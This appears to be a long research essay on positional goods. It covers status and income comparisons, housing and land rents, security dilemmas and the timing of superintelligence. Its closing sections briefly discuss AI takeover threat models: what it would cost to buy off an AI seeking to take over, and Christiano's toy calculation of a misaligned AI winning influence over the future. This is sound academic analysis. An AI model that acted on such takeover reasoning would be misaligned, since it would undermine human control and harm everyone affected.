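Frank explains the order by arguing that people compare what they can see. Bogaerts and Pandelaere (2013) suggest another explanation in *Less is more*. They found that people care more about rank where they have to look at others to judge how well they are doing. The patient in the opening example can tell whether her knee hurts without knowing how other people's knees feel, but it is hard to judge a salary or an exam mark without knowing what other people got.

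A German experiment gives some reason to doubt that visibility is the whole explanation. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked university students to choose repeatedly between a higher income and shorter working hours. When their choice didn't affect their relative income, 36% chose the money, compared with 47% when they could fall behind others, so about one student in nine gave up free time only because others might get ahead. The shift was strongest when the extra income was tied to clothing and shoes, food, education, health or private pensions, and few people know what their acquaintances have in their pension plans. A slow decision-maker faces a similar choice, since deliberation takes time that could go into earning.

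### Do people admit how much they care about rank?

Surveys may make people look more envious than they are, because respondents lose no money by giving an envious answer to a hypothetical question. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the survey evidence is wrong and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Migration seems to support this, since many people leave poor countries for rich ones where they start near the bottom. But migrants may still compare themselves with the people they left behind, and moves within a country provide contrary evidence. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2022) found that people are more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes.

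Behringer and colleagues asked respondents how often they compared themselves with others and made a seven-point scale from the replies. Each extra point raised the chance of a positional answer by 4 percentage points for a child's intelligence, 3.7 for income and only 1.7 for free time, with no clear effect for debt. These differences changed little when they controlled for people's satisfaction with their income and free time, their belief in hard work and their views on growth and the environment. So the answers seem to reflect comparison, at least in part, though people who habitually compare might also exaggerate.

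In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) tested whether people hide their concern for status. They gave 4,934 Americans choices between imaginary situations about income, school grades or car safety. The income situations differed in the respondent's earnings, average earnings and what others believed the respondent earned. For example, a respondent might choose between earning $100,000 with everyone aware of it and earning $90,000 while everyone thinks it is $120,000. In the main version, respondents guessed which option most others would choose and received a bonus of about $2 for accurate guesses. Bottan and colleagues assume that people project their own wishes onto others when they guess, and so reveal those wishes without the embarrassment of admitting to them.

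On average, the guesses imply that people would give up 0.16% of their income to lower everyone else's by 1%. This corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.16, well below the 0.45 from Costa Rica. If everyone else's income doubled, it would then hurt about as much as an 11% pay cut, compared with a 27% cut on the Costa Rican figure. People would also give up 0.26% of their income to make others believe they earned 1% more.

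When Bottan and colleagues asked a different group directly what they preferred, the second result reversed, and people wanted others to think them poorer. This is probably because most people don't like to seem vain, so direct questions probably understate the wish to look rich. But guesses about other people's preferences could overstate it. Bottan and colleagues cite a study by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson in which most people said they cared little about status compared with other people. If people overestimate each other's vanity, their guesses will be too high, and the true figure is somewhere between the guesses and the direct answers.

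Looking rich mattered much more to people than privately knowing that they were richer. Bottan and colleagues found no clear sign that people valued the private knowledge at all, and estimate that it matters at most 19% as much as appearances. Respondents were again divided behind the average, with about 59% preferring lower incomes for others and 41% preferring higher ones, perhaps because richer neighbours pay for better public services. For school grades and car safety, the average respondent wanted others to do better. It is pleasant to live among careful drivers and well-educated people, even for someone who also wants to be known for having the highest marks.

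Another objection is that respondents may want rank for what it brings. The 62% who wanted to be better dressed at an interview presumably wanted the job. Parents who preferred a child with an IQ of 100 among children averaging 90 to one with an IQ of 110 among children averaging 120 may have been thinking of school places. Researchers usually tell people that prices are the same in both worlds, which should stop them worrying that richer neighbours will outbid them for a house. But people don't always take this in. Bottan and colleagues asked three comprehension questions, one of them about house prices, and 31% of respondents got fewer than two right at the first attempt.

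These surveys therefore can't separate status from the other advantages of being ahead. The house buyer loses out if faster buyers overtake him, whether he wants to impress his neighbours or get his children into the local school. But if every school were good, someone who wanted a high rank only for the school place would be content with a lower one.

### Wanting what others can't have

In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) test a related theory, that a person values a thing more when other people want it and can't get it. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas teaches, one experiment involved 274 people who had earned $15 in an unrelated study. Each could submit one secret bid of up to that amount for a custom T-shirt, and the highest bidder won.

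Imas and Madarász describe the experiment's three versions in a VoxEU column. In the first, everyone in a group could bid. In the second, the experimenters publicly excluded some people at random before the auction. In the third, everyone first rated how much they wanted the shirt, and the experimenters excluded those who wanted it least.

Ordinary auction theory predicts that people will bid less when they have fewer competitors. If bidders' valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best bid is 90% of what the shirt is worth to the bidder in a group of ten, and 80% in a group of five. But when the experimenters excluded people at random, average bids almost doubled. In an earlier version of the paper, Imas and Madarasz (2021) report that the effect was absent when the people excluded were known to value the shirt less. So exclusion raised bids only when bidders believed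 that the people excluded wanted the shirt.

In a second experiment, people could simply buy a product, and the amount they were willing to pay also roughly doubled when they learned that a random subset of others wouldn't be allowed to buy it. Imas points out in *What will be scarce?* that the participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off to each other. He has since found that exclusivity adds less to the value of art made with AI.

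This result is hard to reconcile with Bottan and colleagues' finding that private superiority matters little. One possible reason is that people can benefit from their neighbours' higher incomes, for example through better public services, but not from strangers having the same T-shirt. The stakes were also small, and some participants may have been freer with the $15 they had just received than with their own money. If the effect does extend to larger purchases, slow buyers miss out on the thing they wanted, and their disappointment makes it worth more to the fast buyers, who will then bid even higher for the next one.

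### Neighbours, colleagues and public tax records

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer compared answers from a national survey, which interviewed about 10,000 Americans twice, with average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, which implies a γ for income close to 1.

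That is far above the estimates from choice experiments, and the result depends on how large an area counts as the neighbourhood. In the Gallup-Healthways Well-Being Index, another American survey, people report higher wellbeing when their ZIP code has a higher median income, but lower wellbeing when their metropolitan area does. Better local services could explain the first pattern, and a higher cost of living could explain the second. In that case, much of the harm from living in a rich region comes from higher prices rather than envy.

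Hopkins's models differ on whether people care about their rank or their distance from the average. In *Money and Happiness* (2010), Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore studied about 12,000 British adults and found that the rank of a person's income predicted their life satisfaction. Once they allowed for rank, neither the amount of that income nor the average income of similar people had any effect. This is some evidence for the models in which only rank matters.

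In surveys like these, people with rich neighbours may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) note in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* that causal evidence on income comparisons is still limited. Some of the best evidence comes from cases where people suddenly found out what others earned.

In 2008, a Californian newspaper put the salaries of all state employees online. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of University of California staff about the website, and later surveyed them along with staff who hadn't received the email. More than 6,000 people replied. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work and made people more likely to say they would look for another job. It did not raise satisfaction among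 those paid more than the median.

This asymmetry fits Hopkins's case in which people compare themselves only with those above them, so those at the top have little reason to support general restraint. Everyone else was not harmed by what others earned until they looked it up.

Norwegians' incomes had long been public in tax records, but in 2001 the records became easy to search online, and many people looked up others they knew. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, compared surveys from 1985 to 2013 and estimated that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Because the change made incomes easier to find without altering them, this supports Bottan and colleagues' view that being seen to be rich is a large part of the attraction of being rich, though poorer people may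 also have learned for the first time how far behind they were.

Falling behind may also affect how well people perform. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) reports that professional athletes paid less than the average play worse as the gap grows, and that the effect is larger in successful teams. Some of this link could arise because clubs offer less to players they expect to decline. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about models in which people respond to a rival's lead by trying harder.

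Two other studies looked at what people buy. Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders there. This is close to an ideal experiment, because chance decides whose neighbours get richer. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011), Peter Kuhn and colleagues found that non-entrants who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other non-entrants did. They hadn't received any money, so a neighbour's new car seems to have made some of them want a better one, though they might simply have become more interested in cars.

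In *Status Goods*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2017) worked with an Indonesian bank to offer some well-paid customers a platinum credit card and others the same benefits on a card without the platinum name. About 21% accepted the platinum card, compared with 14% for the plain one. Customers were also more likely to use the platinum card where other people could see it. In a second experiment, existing platinum cardholders became keener on a more exclusive diamond card when the platinum card became available to people with lower incomes. The bank hadn't reduced their benefits, so they were responding to a positional externality, the loss of status caused by opening the card to more people.

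### Does economic growth make people happier?

If people care about relative income, their happiness should grow more slowly than their incomes. Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that economic growth hardly makes people happier at all. Within a country at any given time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people. But average happiness in the United States had barely changed since the 1940s, although incomes had risen a great deal. This contrast is known as the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their incomes against other people's, so a general rise in incomes leaves them no happier.

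Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the facts in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). With data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poorer ones, and that income and satisfaction are about as strongly related between countries as within them. If only income relative to others in the same country mattered, people in richer countries would be no more satisfied. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that happiness usually rose as countries' economies grew, though the United States was an exception.

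Easterlin and several colleagues replied in *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010). They accepted that happiness rises and falls with the economy over a few years but found no connection between growth and happiness over ten years or more. Their examples included China, South Korea and Chile, where incomes had grown very quickly without a matching rise in happiness.

The dispute is partly about whether people mean the same thing by "happy". Alpizar and colleagues mention an objection from Kjell Arne Brekke and Siddiqur Osmani that people may judge their happiness against what is normal in their society. If that standard rises with income, a person who reports being very happy in a rich country is happier than one who gives the same answer in a poor country. Average answers could then stay level for decades while people's lives improved.

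Even if happiness stays flat as countries grow, comparison probably isn't the only cause. In the Costa Rican formula, doubling only one person's income doubles that person's satisfaction. With a γ of 0.45, doubling everyone's income still raises satisfaction by 46%, and it would have no effect only if γ were 1. Alpizar and colleagues show that the γ for income is a weighted average of the γs for the things people spend extra income on. The γ for income could therefore equal 1 only if people valued all of those things, including bread and insurance, purely by comparison.

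People may also get used to what they have, which would keep happiness flat even if they had no one to compare themselves with. The sociologist Art Alderson calls this a hedonic treadmill, as distinct from the positional one, and concludes from his own survey that the effect of income on wellbeing in the United States is largely relative. The distinction matters for restraint because someone who goes slowly on a positional treadmill falls behind and is unhappier for it. If people merely get used to their gains, those who rush ahead will soon be no happier than before, and the person who went slowly will have lost very little.

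### Differences between countries and people

Most of this evidence comes from rich Western countries, and some of the patterns don't hold elsewhere. About half the Costa Rican students would give up a substantial amount of holiday to do better than others, compared with only 20% of the American respondents in a similar trade-off. In Costa Rica, women gave more positional answers than men, but in Germany there was no significant difference. Left-wing voters in Costa Rica cared more than others about relative income. In Germany, supporters of the centre-right Christian Democrats were 12 percentage points more likely than people with no party preference to give a positional answer about income.

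Other people's success can even be welcome. Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that people in South Africa were more satisfied when others nearby earned more, perhaps because neighbours there help each other in hard times. In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found that Russians after the fall of communism were more satisfied when people with similar skills and jobs were doing well. The economy was so unstable that they apparently took other people's gains as a sign of what they might soon earn themselves.

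## Do health, comfort and consumption lose little when people go slowly?

A cure works just as well if other people got it first, and a house is no colder because the neighbours heated theirs sooner. In surveys, health and safety are among the things people care least about having more of than others do. People's desire for them also tends to level off once they have enough, so even someone who falls far behind in resources may lose only a small part of what they want. This doesn't hold for someone who wants an ever larger share of all resources, because that desire has no limit.

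Slow people can also use what fast people discover. Rivals with faster systems pay for the failed experiments, and once they know how to make a drug or a cheap heat pump, others can use that knowledge without using it up. In the earlier example of unequal growth, the slower person had 259 units after ten years and a value of 0.963, against 0.984 for the faster one. Suppose that faster firms also make everything 10% cheaper each year. After ten years, the slower person's 259 units buy what 744 would have bought at the start, which gives a value of 0.987, more than the faster person's 0.984 without the price cuts. Even someone whose income never grew would reach 0.966.

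But people who go slowly lose little only if others go fast. If everyone reviews every decision, cheaper goods and new cures arrive later for everyone. The argument therefore supports one person's restraint better than everyone's, and the difference matters most for people who may not live long enough to receive the delayed benefits.

### Does death set a deadline?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

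In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching at once gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33% if AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

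Bostrom then considers what happens if people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it to 18%, which adds 28 years of expected life. But each person also has about a one in 40 chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would give them 1,120 expected years, an expected loss of 28 years. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best wait is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and with 5% it is best to launch immediately.

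Other assumptions change these dates. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to zero. In most of his scenarios, Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study. The best pause is longer if people are dying more slowly. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if other medicine has already cut mortality to the level expected after a launch.

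In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, most of what living people want, and whether they consent. He thinks that few people would accept even a 1% risk of everyone being killed in return for living to 1,000, and that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. His claim about the 1% risk is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom has no better evidence that people would make the trades that are optimal in his model.

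Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand, but a count of healthy years does not measure any of this. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from the interests of existing people, which he regards as only one part of ethics.

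Another commenter showed how much the missing parts matter by rerunning the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With the 20% starting risk, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Expected life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch drops from almost 19% to about 6%. So a fairly modest concern for people not yet born is enough to overturn the case for hurrying.

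### One person's delay and everyone's delay

Bostrom's figures apply when the whole world waits. One person who decides slowly neither delays the launch nor escapes its risks, but can put off their own use of the treatments that follow.

People lose much less this way. Suppose the launch has gone well and someone takes three weeks to decide whether to have a rejuvenation treatment. With Bostrom's one in 40 yearly chance of dying, the risk of dying in those three weeks is about 0.14%, which takes two years off an expected 1,400. For a very old person with a one in ten chance of dying each year, the same delay takes off about eight years.

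A person who waits while others go ahead can also learn from them. Imagine that the treatment kills 10% of the people who have it in the first year, and that doctors learn enough from these deaths to halve the risk afterwards:

| Yearly chance of dying untreated | Expected years if treated now | Expected years if treated in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1,260 | about 1,297 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,260 | about 1,197 |

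The average person does better to wait, but the very old are better off going first. But if everybody waits, doctors learn nothing from patients, so the second-year risk stays at 10%.

Rivals don't cause the loss in any of these cases. Death can make the loss from restraint very large, especially for the old and the sick, but it doesn't make health a positional good.

### When patients have to queue

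Rivals do matter when care is scarce. A kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another, and a leading surgeon can treat only a limited number of patients each week.

How much a slow patient loses then depends on how the hospital decides who goes first. Suppose 20 patients learn on the same day that they need an operation, and the one surgeon who performs it can treat one of them a week. Nineteen have AI systems that put them on the list within the hour. If the twentieth lets her system do the same, her place is random, and on average her operation comes between weeks 10 and 11. If she takes three weeks to think it over, she is last and has to wait until week 20, more than nine weeks longer than that average.

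If the hospital instead ranks patients by medical need and hers is the most urgent case, she goes to the front of the list when she decides. She has her operation in week four rather than week one, so she loses only the time she spent thinking. The hospital could get much the same result by letting patients hold a place on the list while they decide.

If the surgeon sells places to the highest bidders, a large income helps more than a quick decision, and a patient who has let rivals grow richer for ten years may be unable to afford one. This scarcity may end, since the supply of this care would no longer be fixed if machines could operate as well as the best surgeons, or if laboratories could grow kidneys. Slow patients are most at risk of missing out in the years before that, when AI has sped up bidding and booking but hasn't yet increased the supply of surgeons or organs.

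### Does low rank make people ill?

Health would not be an absolute good if low rank itself damaged it, because a colleague's promotion could then shorten someone's life without reducing their medicine, food or pay.

Much of the evidence comes from the British civil service. *Biology and Health Inequality* (Brunner, 2007) describes the first Whitehall study, of heart disease among 17,530 civil servants in London. They were middle-aged men with stable jobs and regular wages, so few can have been destitute, yet those in lower grades had more heart disease. *Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality* reports that in a later study, Whitehall II, people in the lowest occupational positions died at 1.62 times the rate of those in the highest, after adjusting for age and sex. In GAZEL, a French study, the ratio was 1.94.

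Brunner sees parallels between civil servants and other primates that live in hierarchies, and thinks low status causes disease partly through hormones and the nervous system. If that is right, some of the harm comes from low rank itself, regardless of material conditions.

Unhealthy habits are a rival explanation. In Whitehall II, differences in behaviour such as smoking, diet and exercise accounted for 75% of the gap in death rates, though the margin of error was wide. In the French GAZEL study, they accounted for only 19%. The gap in GAZEL was at least as large, so habits can't be the main cause everywhere. Rank could still affect health through habits, because people may smoke more when they feel looked down on.

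*Socioeconomic Status and Subclinical Coronary Disease in the Whitehall II Epidemiological Study* found that people in lower job grades also had less control over their work, smaller social networks and more money worries. Some of the gap may date from before people's careers began. *The role of working conditions in educational differences*, a study of Swedish men, found that social position, health and habits in childhood and adolescence explained part of the higher mortality among less educated men. Physically demanding work explained more of the rest than lack of control at work did.

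A slow decision-maker who falls in rank but keeps a secure income and an easy job may stay just as healthy if heavy work and money worries cause most of the harm, but comfort won't fully protect them if low standing is harmful in itself. The Whitehall studies can't separate these explanations, because rank and conditions nearly always change together.

### Do Oscar winners live longer?

Film stars offer a way to study status among people who are mostly not poor. In *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, Redelmeier and Singh (2022) revisit their 2001 claim that performers who won an Oscar lived 3.9 years longer than co-stars who didn't.

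The 2001 result was flawed because the analysis credited winners with the years they had lived before winning, when the prize could not yet have helped them. Statisticians call this immortal time bias. An actor who won at 70 must have lived to 70, whereas one who died at 45 without an Oscar counted as a loser, even though he might have won later. *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, by Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley, corrected for this bias in 2006, and the advantage shrank to about one year and was no longer statistically significant.

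The argument continued after the correction. In their 2022 update, Redelmeier and Singh followed 2,111 performers and counted a performer as a winner only from the year of the first win. They estimated a life expectancy of 81.3 years for winners and 76.2 for co-stars who had never been nominated, a larger difference than they had found in 2001. Winners may still have differed from the others in ways the model didn't capture, such as being healthier to begin with.

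Nominees who never won had a life expectancy of 76.4 years, almost the same as co-stars who were never nominated. If winning does lengthen life, it doesn't seem to shorten the losers' lives, as it would if one person's win damaged another's health. The study can't rule out a small harm to everyone who goes without a prize, because it has no comparison group from a world without Oscars.

### How faster rivals can raise the price of a home

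Someone who is healthy and doesn't care about rank still needs somewhere to live. Suppose a good school admits children from 100 nearby homes, and many more than 100 families want to live in them. The homes go to the families who can pay most, so the family with the 60th highest income gets one. Then AI raises the incomes of 50 poorer families above that family's. It drops to 110th and can no longer get one of these homes, although its income hasn't fallen and the school is no worse.

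It is less obvious whether cheap AI-made goods will push up the price of land in general. In a model by Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, people divide their resources between a good that AI makes ever more cheaply, a fixed-supply good such as land, and everything else. The total rent on land is

rent = (*β*/*γ*) × (*M* − *qX*)

where *M* is all the resources in the economy, *qX* is the amount that goes into making the automated good, and *β* and *γ* are the weights people give to land and to everything else. Suppose *M* is 100, *β*/*γ* is one half, and the automated good takes up 60. The rent is then 20. If automation cuts spending on the good to 20, the rent doubles to 40. But if the good becomes so cheap that people buy far more of it and spend 70, the rent falls to 15. Land therefore becomes dearer only if people spend less in total on the automated good.

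How much people lose in health, comfort and consumption by going slowly depends on how quickly they tire of having more. In Song's model with identical people, a person with the saturating preference used earlier, *c*/(*c* + 10), starts to spend less in total on consumption once they have more than 10 units, which give half the maximum benefit. Beyond that point, further automation frees money for land. This complicates the case that comfort tolerates delay. As people get closer to having all the comfort they can use, a slow person loses less by having less of it, but everyone else has more money left to bid for homes.

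Song's simulations use invented numbers, and the model leaves out new construction and concern for status and holds total resources fixed. If AI makes most people much richer, land prices could rise for that reason alone.

### When one income doubles and the others rise tenfold

Suppose 100 tenants each have an income of 100 and spend a fifth of it on land. There are 100 plots, so each tenant rents one for 20. AI then raises the incomes of 99 tenants to 1,000. The remaining tenant reviews everything her AI system does, and her income rises only to 200. Total income rises from 10,000 to 99,200. If the price of land rises in proportion, a plot costs about 198.

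A fifth of the woman's income is now 40, which rents only a fifth of a plot. She could keep her whole plot, but she would have less than 2 left for everything else. If she moves to the smaller plot, she has 160 to spend on other things, which buys twice as much as before even if none of them has become cheaper.

Whether she is better off depends on how much land matters to her. If her satisfaction is land^0.2 × other goods^0.8, the preference that leads someone to spend a fifth of their income on land, it rises by 26%. If land takes 40% of her budget and the exponents change to match, it falls by 20%. The turning point is a land share of about 30%. This calculation is generous, because in the formula enough other goods can make up for having only a fifth of a plot, and a real family may not be able to live on that little land.

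If she owned the plot, she could stay where she was and spend all 200 on other goods, unless a property tax rose with the price of land. Song's general rule is that the share of the land a person uses is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership. With a weight of 20% on ownership, and leaving the automated good aside, a woman with 0.2% of the purchasing power and one of the 100 plots uses 0.36% of the land. Without the plot she would use 0.16%. The owner uses less than her whole plot only because, at the new price, she prefers to rent out part of it and buy other things. The tenant doesn't have that choice, and she now has to bid against landlords who have grown rich from the rents.

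Prices can be low even when supply is fixed. In Song's simulations, the rent on a fixed stock of computing equipment falls from 64 almost to zero when better technology gets more out of each machine, but rises from 446 to 607 when there is a hard limit on how much the machines can produce. Similarly, if a hospital has a fixed number of scanners, the queue may disappear if AI shortens each scan, but it won't if every patient still needs half an hour in the machine.

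### What keeps the loss small

A person who goes slowly needs enough income to buy the cheaper goods that others have learned to make. Governments could give people cash or the goods themselves. Song finds that, for the same cost, cash leaves people at least as satisfied by their own standards, while handing out the goods is the cheapest way to ensure that everyone gets a minimum amount of them. A fixed cash payment would protect people's access to food and medicine as prices fell, but it would do little for the tenant whose rent went from 20 to 198. She would need a payment that rose with rents, a secure tenancy or a home of her own.

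The discoveries also have to be sold to her at close to what they cost to produce. Song assumes that producers compete, and warns that a firm with market power can keep its price high even when production costs almost nothing. If a cure costs 5 to make and its only producer charges 500, people who grew rich by delegating can buy it now, while she may have to wait until the patent expires. That could take years, which matters far more if she has cancer than if she has a stiff knee.

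Even with cheap cures and a steady income, how much someone loses by going slowly depends largely on how far she relies on things nobody can make more of. Someone who owns a house in a small town and uses an ordinary clinic can take a long time over most decisions and lose little. A tenant who already spends 40% of her income on a flat near her work is past the turning point in the example, and could end up worse off even as her income doubles.

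## Do power, security and influence over the future behave like positional goods?

The tenant loses land to richer bidders whether or not any of them cares about rank. Military security depends even more directly on other people. If a country keeps the same army while its neighbour doubles in strength, the country becomes less safe, even if its citizens only want to be left alone. Security is therefore a positional good that people can want without caring about rank.

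The political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, so states that want peace may still arm against each other. Jervis argues that this dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win. A country with 100 units of force is then safe beside a neighbour with 200, and can take its time over new weapons, including those that use AI. If an attacker needs only a slight advantage, the same country is in danger once its neighbour has 101.

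Bargaining power is relative too. Suppose two firms are negotiating over a joint project worth 100, and each could earn 20 elsewhere. If each gets its 20 and they share the remaining 60 equally, both end up with 50. Then one firm's AI system finds it an alternative worth 50. That leaves only 30 to share, so that firm gets 65 and the other gets 35. The other firm has lost 15, although its own alternative is still worth 20.

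### When do states refuse a deal that would enrich both?

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued about how much states care about such comparisons. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed states care mainly about absolute gains (what they get themselves) and thought international institutions could help them cooperate. Realists thought states also worry about relative gains (what they get compared with others). Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) made the realist case that institutionalists had misunderstood why states are reluctant to cooperate when no authority stands above them. Inspectors can reassure a state that its partner isn't cheating, but they can't ease its fear of what an honest partner will do with its profits. As Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains, a state can spend new wealth on schools or on weapons, so its partner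 may prefer no trade to trade on very unequal terms.

Suppose a trade agreement would make country A richer by 10 and country B richer by 30. One way to express the realist worry is

A's satisfaction = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is A's gain, *W* is B's gain and *k* is how much A minds the gap. A's satisfaction from the deal is 10 − 20*k*, so it refuses if *k* is above one half. But this explains the refusal only by assuming that A dislikes being behind.

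Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, looked for the explanation in states' circumstances instead of their preferences. A simple example, not taken from his model, shows how this can work. Countries A and B each start with wealth of 50 and care only about their own final wealth. An agreement would raise A's wealth to 60 and B's to 80. Either country could then start a war, which would cost each side 5, and the winner would take all 140. If a country's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its wealth, B's chance is 80²/(80² + 60²), or 64%.

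War would bring B an average of 0.64 × 140 − 5 = 84.6, which is better than 80. It would leave A with an average of 45.4, less than the 50 it started with. Without the agreement neither country would attack, because fighting at even odds for a total of 100 would bring each an average of only 45. A therefore refuses a deal that would enrich both countries, even though it doesn't mind B being richer.

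If war costs each side 10 instead of 5, B gets only 79.6 from fighting, so it prefers peace and A can safely accept the deal. Powell (1996) later relates the risk of war to the gap between the distribution of power and the existing distribution of benefits. Under the agreement, B has 57% of the wealth but a 64% chance of winning a war. That gap is worth 9.6 units to B, which is enough to make it fight when war costs 5 but not when it costs 10.

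The countries could also save the agreement by sharing the gains more evenly. When war costs 5, B has no reason to attack if it ends up with 75 and A with 65. Both are then better off than without a deal, though A would prefer 70 each. James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), points out that states nearly always have many possible treaties and have to bargain over which one to adopt before they can enforce it.

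The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that all gains from dividing a contested good are relative. When China and India reaffirmed their existing border arrangements in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. On this view, any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit and doesn't change who got the land. That is true of the land, but avoiding a war can be worth more to both sides than the territory they give up. In the trade example, each extra unit of the 40 that A gets leaves one less for B, but neither gets any of it unless they agree.

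### Two rivals or many?

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states, but that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose A compares itself with the average of all other countries. If B is the only other country, the original agreement leaves A 20 behind. If there are ten others and only A and B sign, the others gain 3 on average and A ends up 7 ahead. If A refuses and a third country signs in its place on the same terms, the others gain 4 on average and A falls 4 behind, so A should sign even if it cares only about relative gains.

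In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof, which he said did not depend on those assumptions. But if country A fears only an invasion by country B, the wealth of nine other countries does little to protect A unless they would help defend it. A country with one serious rival in military AI may therefore be closer to the two-country case, even though many other countries exist.

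Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep each other restrained by threatening to retaliate, as in the earlier contest between two people. That threat does not work if the first betrayal destroys the victim. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that rivals are playing a different game once one of them can destroy the other. Restraint is also most dangerous then, because a conquered country cannot speed up later.

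### When everyone draws on a finite stock

People can also want a large share of something without fearing or envying anyone. Someone with a linear preference might want as many happy lives or as much forest as possible. If they have 30 units of resources, they don't care whether a rival has 70 or 700, so the resources are not a positional good. But if only 100 units exist, every unit the rival takes is one they can't have.

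Suppose two people would each get 50 units if they moved at the same speed, but one moves faster and claims 70, leaving 30 for the other. If the slower person's preference is linear, they lose 40% of the value they would have had. If it is the saturating preference *c*/(*c* + 1), where *c* is the number of units they get, their value falls from 0.980 to 0.968, a loss of about 1%.

The 40% loss assumes that the slower person places no value on what the rival does with the resources. If each unit the rival holds is worth half as much to the slower person as one of their own, the total falls from 50 + 25 = 75 to 30 + 35 = 65, a loss of 13%. If both want exactly the same thing, such as more forest, the slower person loses nothing and has no need to hurry.

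Linear preferences also make people harder to buy off. Someone with a linear preference values an even chance of getting all 100 units or nothing as much as 50 units for certain. Someone with the saturating preference would give up that gamble for one unit. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies this reasoning to AI systems that might try to take over. It finds that an AI with a linear preference would need an offer of more than half the universe to make cooperation worthwhile, and suggests that companies train AIs to value extra resources less and less.

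In principle, a slow person could trade with a fast one for a better outcome. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that most people have fairly ordinary ideas about a good future, while a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all other accessible galaxies to the smaller group, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups with different linear preferences have much less to offer each other, because each would use every galaxy for something the other thinks almost worthless. They might find a use that serves both aims, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely if each aim requires something very specific.

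### Can people copy a faster rival's strategy?

Someone with a linear preference might still avoid falling behind by copying the faster rival. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers this possibility for humans facing an AI with different goals. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. If humans start with 99% of the resources, they should then end up with about 99% of the influence.

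The assumption rests on the idea that resources are useful for almost any purpose. An AI that wants paperclips and a group that wants happy people might both buy land, build factories and defend themselves in the same way, and differ only in what they finally make. The assumption doesn't cover people who choose not to use the comparable strategy. If the best strategy requires fast AI, those who refuse to use it could still lose most of their influence.

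Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption might fail, the last of which is that humans care about things besides the distant future. Suppose an AI has 1% of all resources and spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it. The AI spends 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI gets 1/10.9 of the influence, or roughly 10%. If the AI started with 10% of the resources, it would spend 10 units against the humans' 9 and get more than half.

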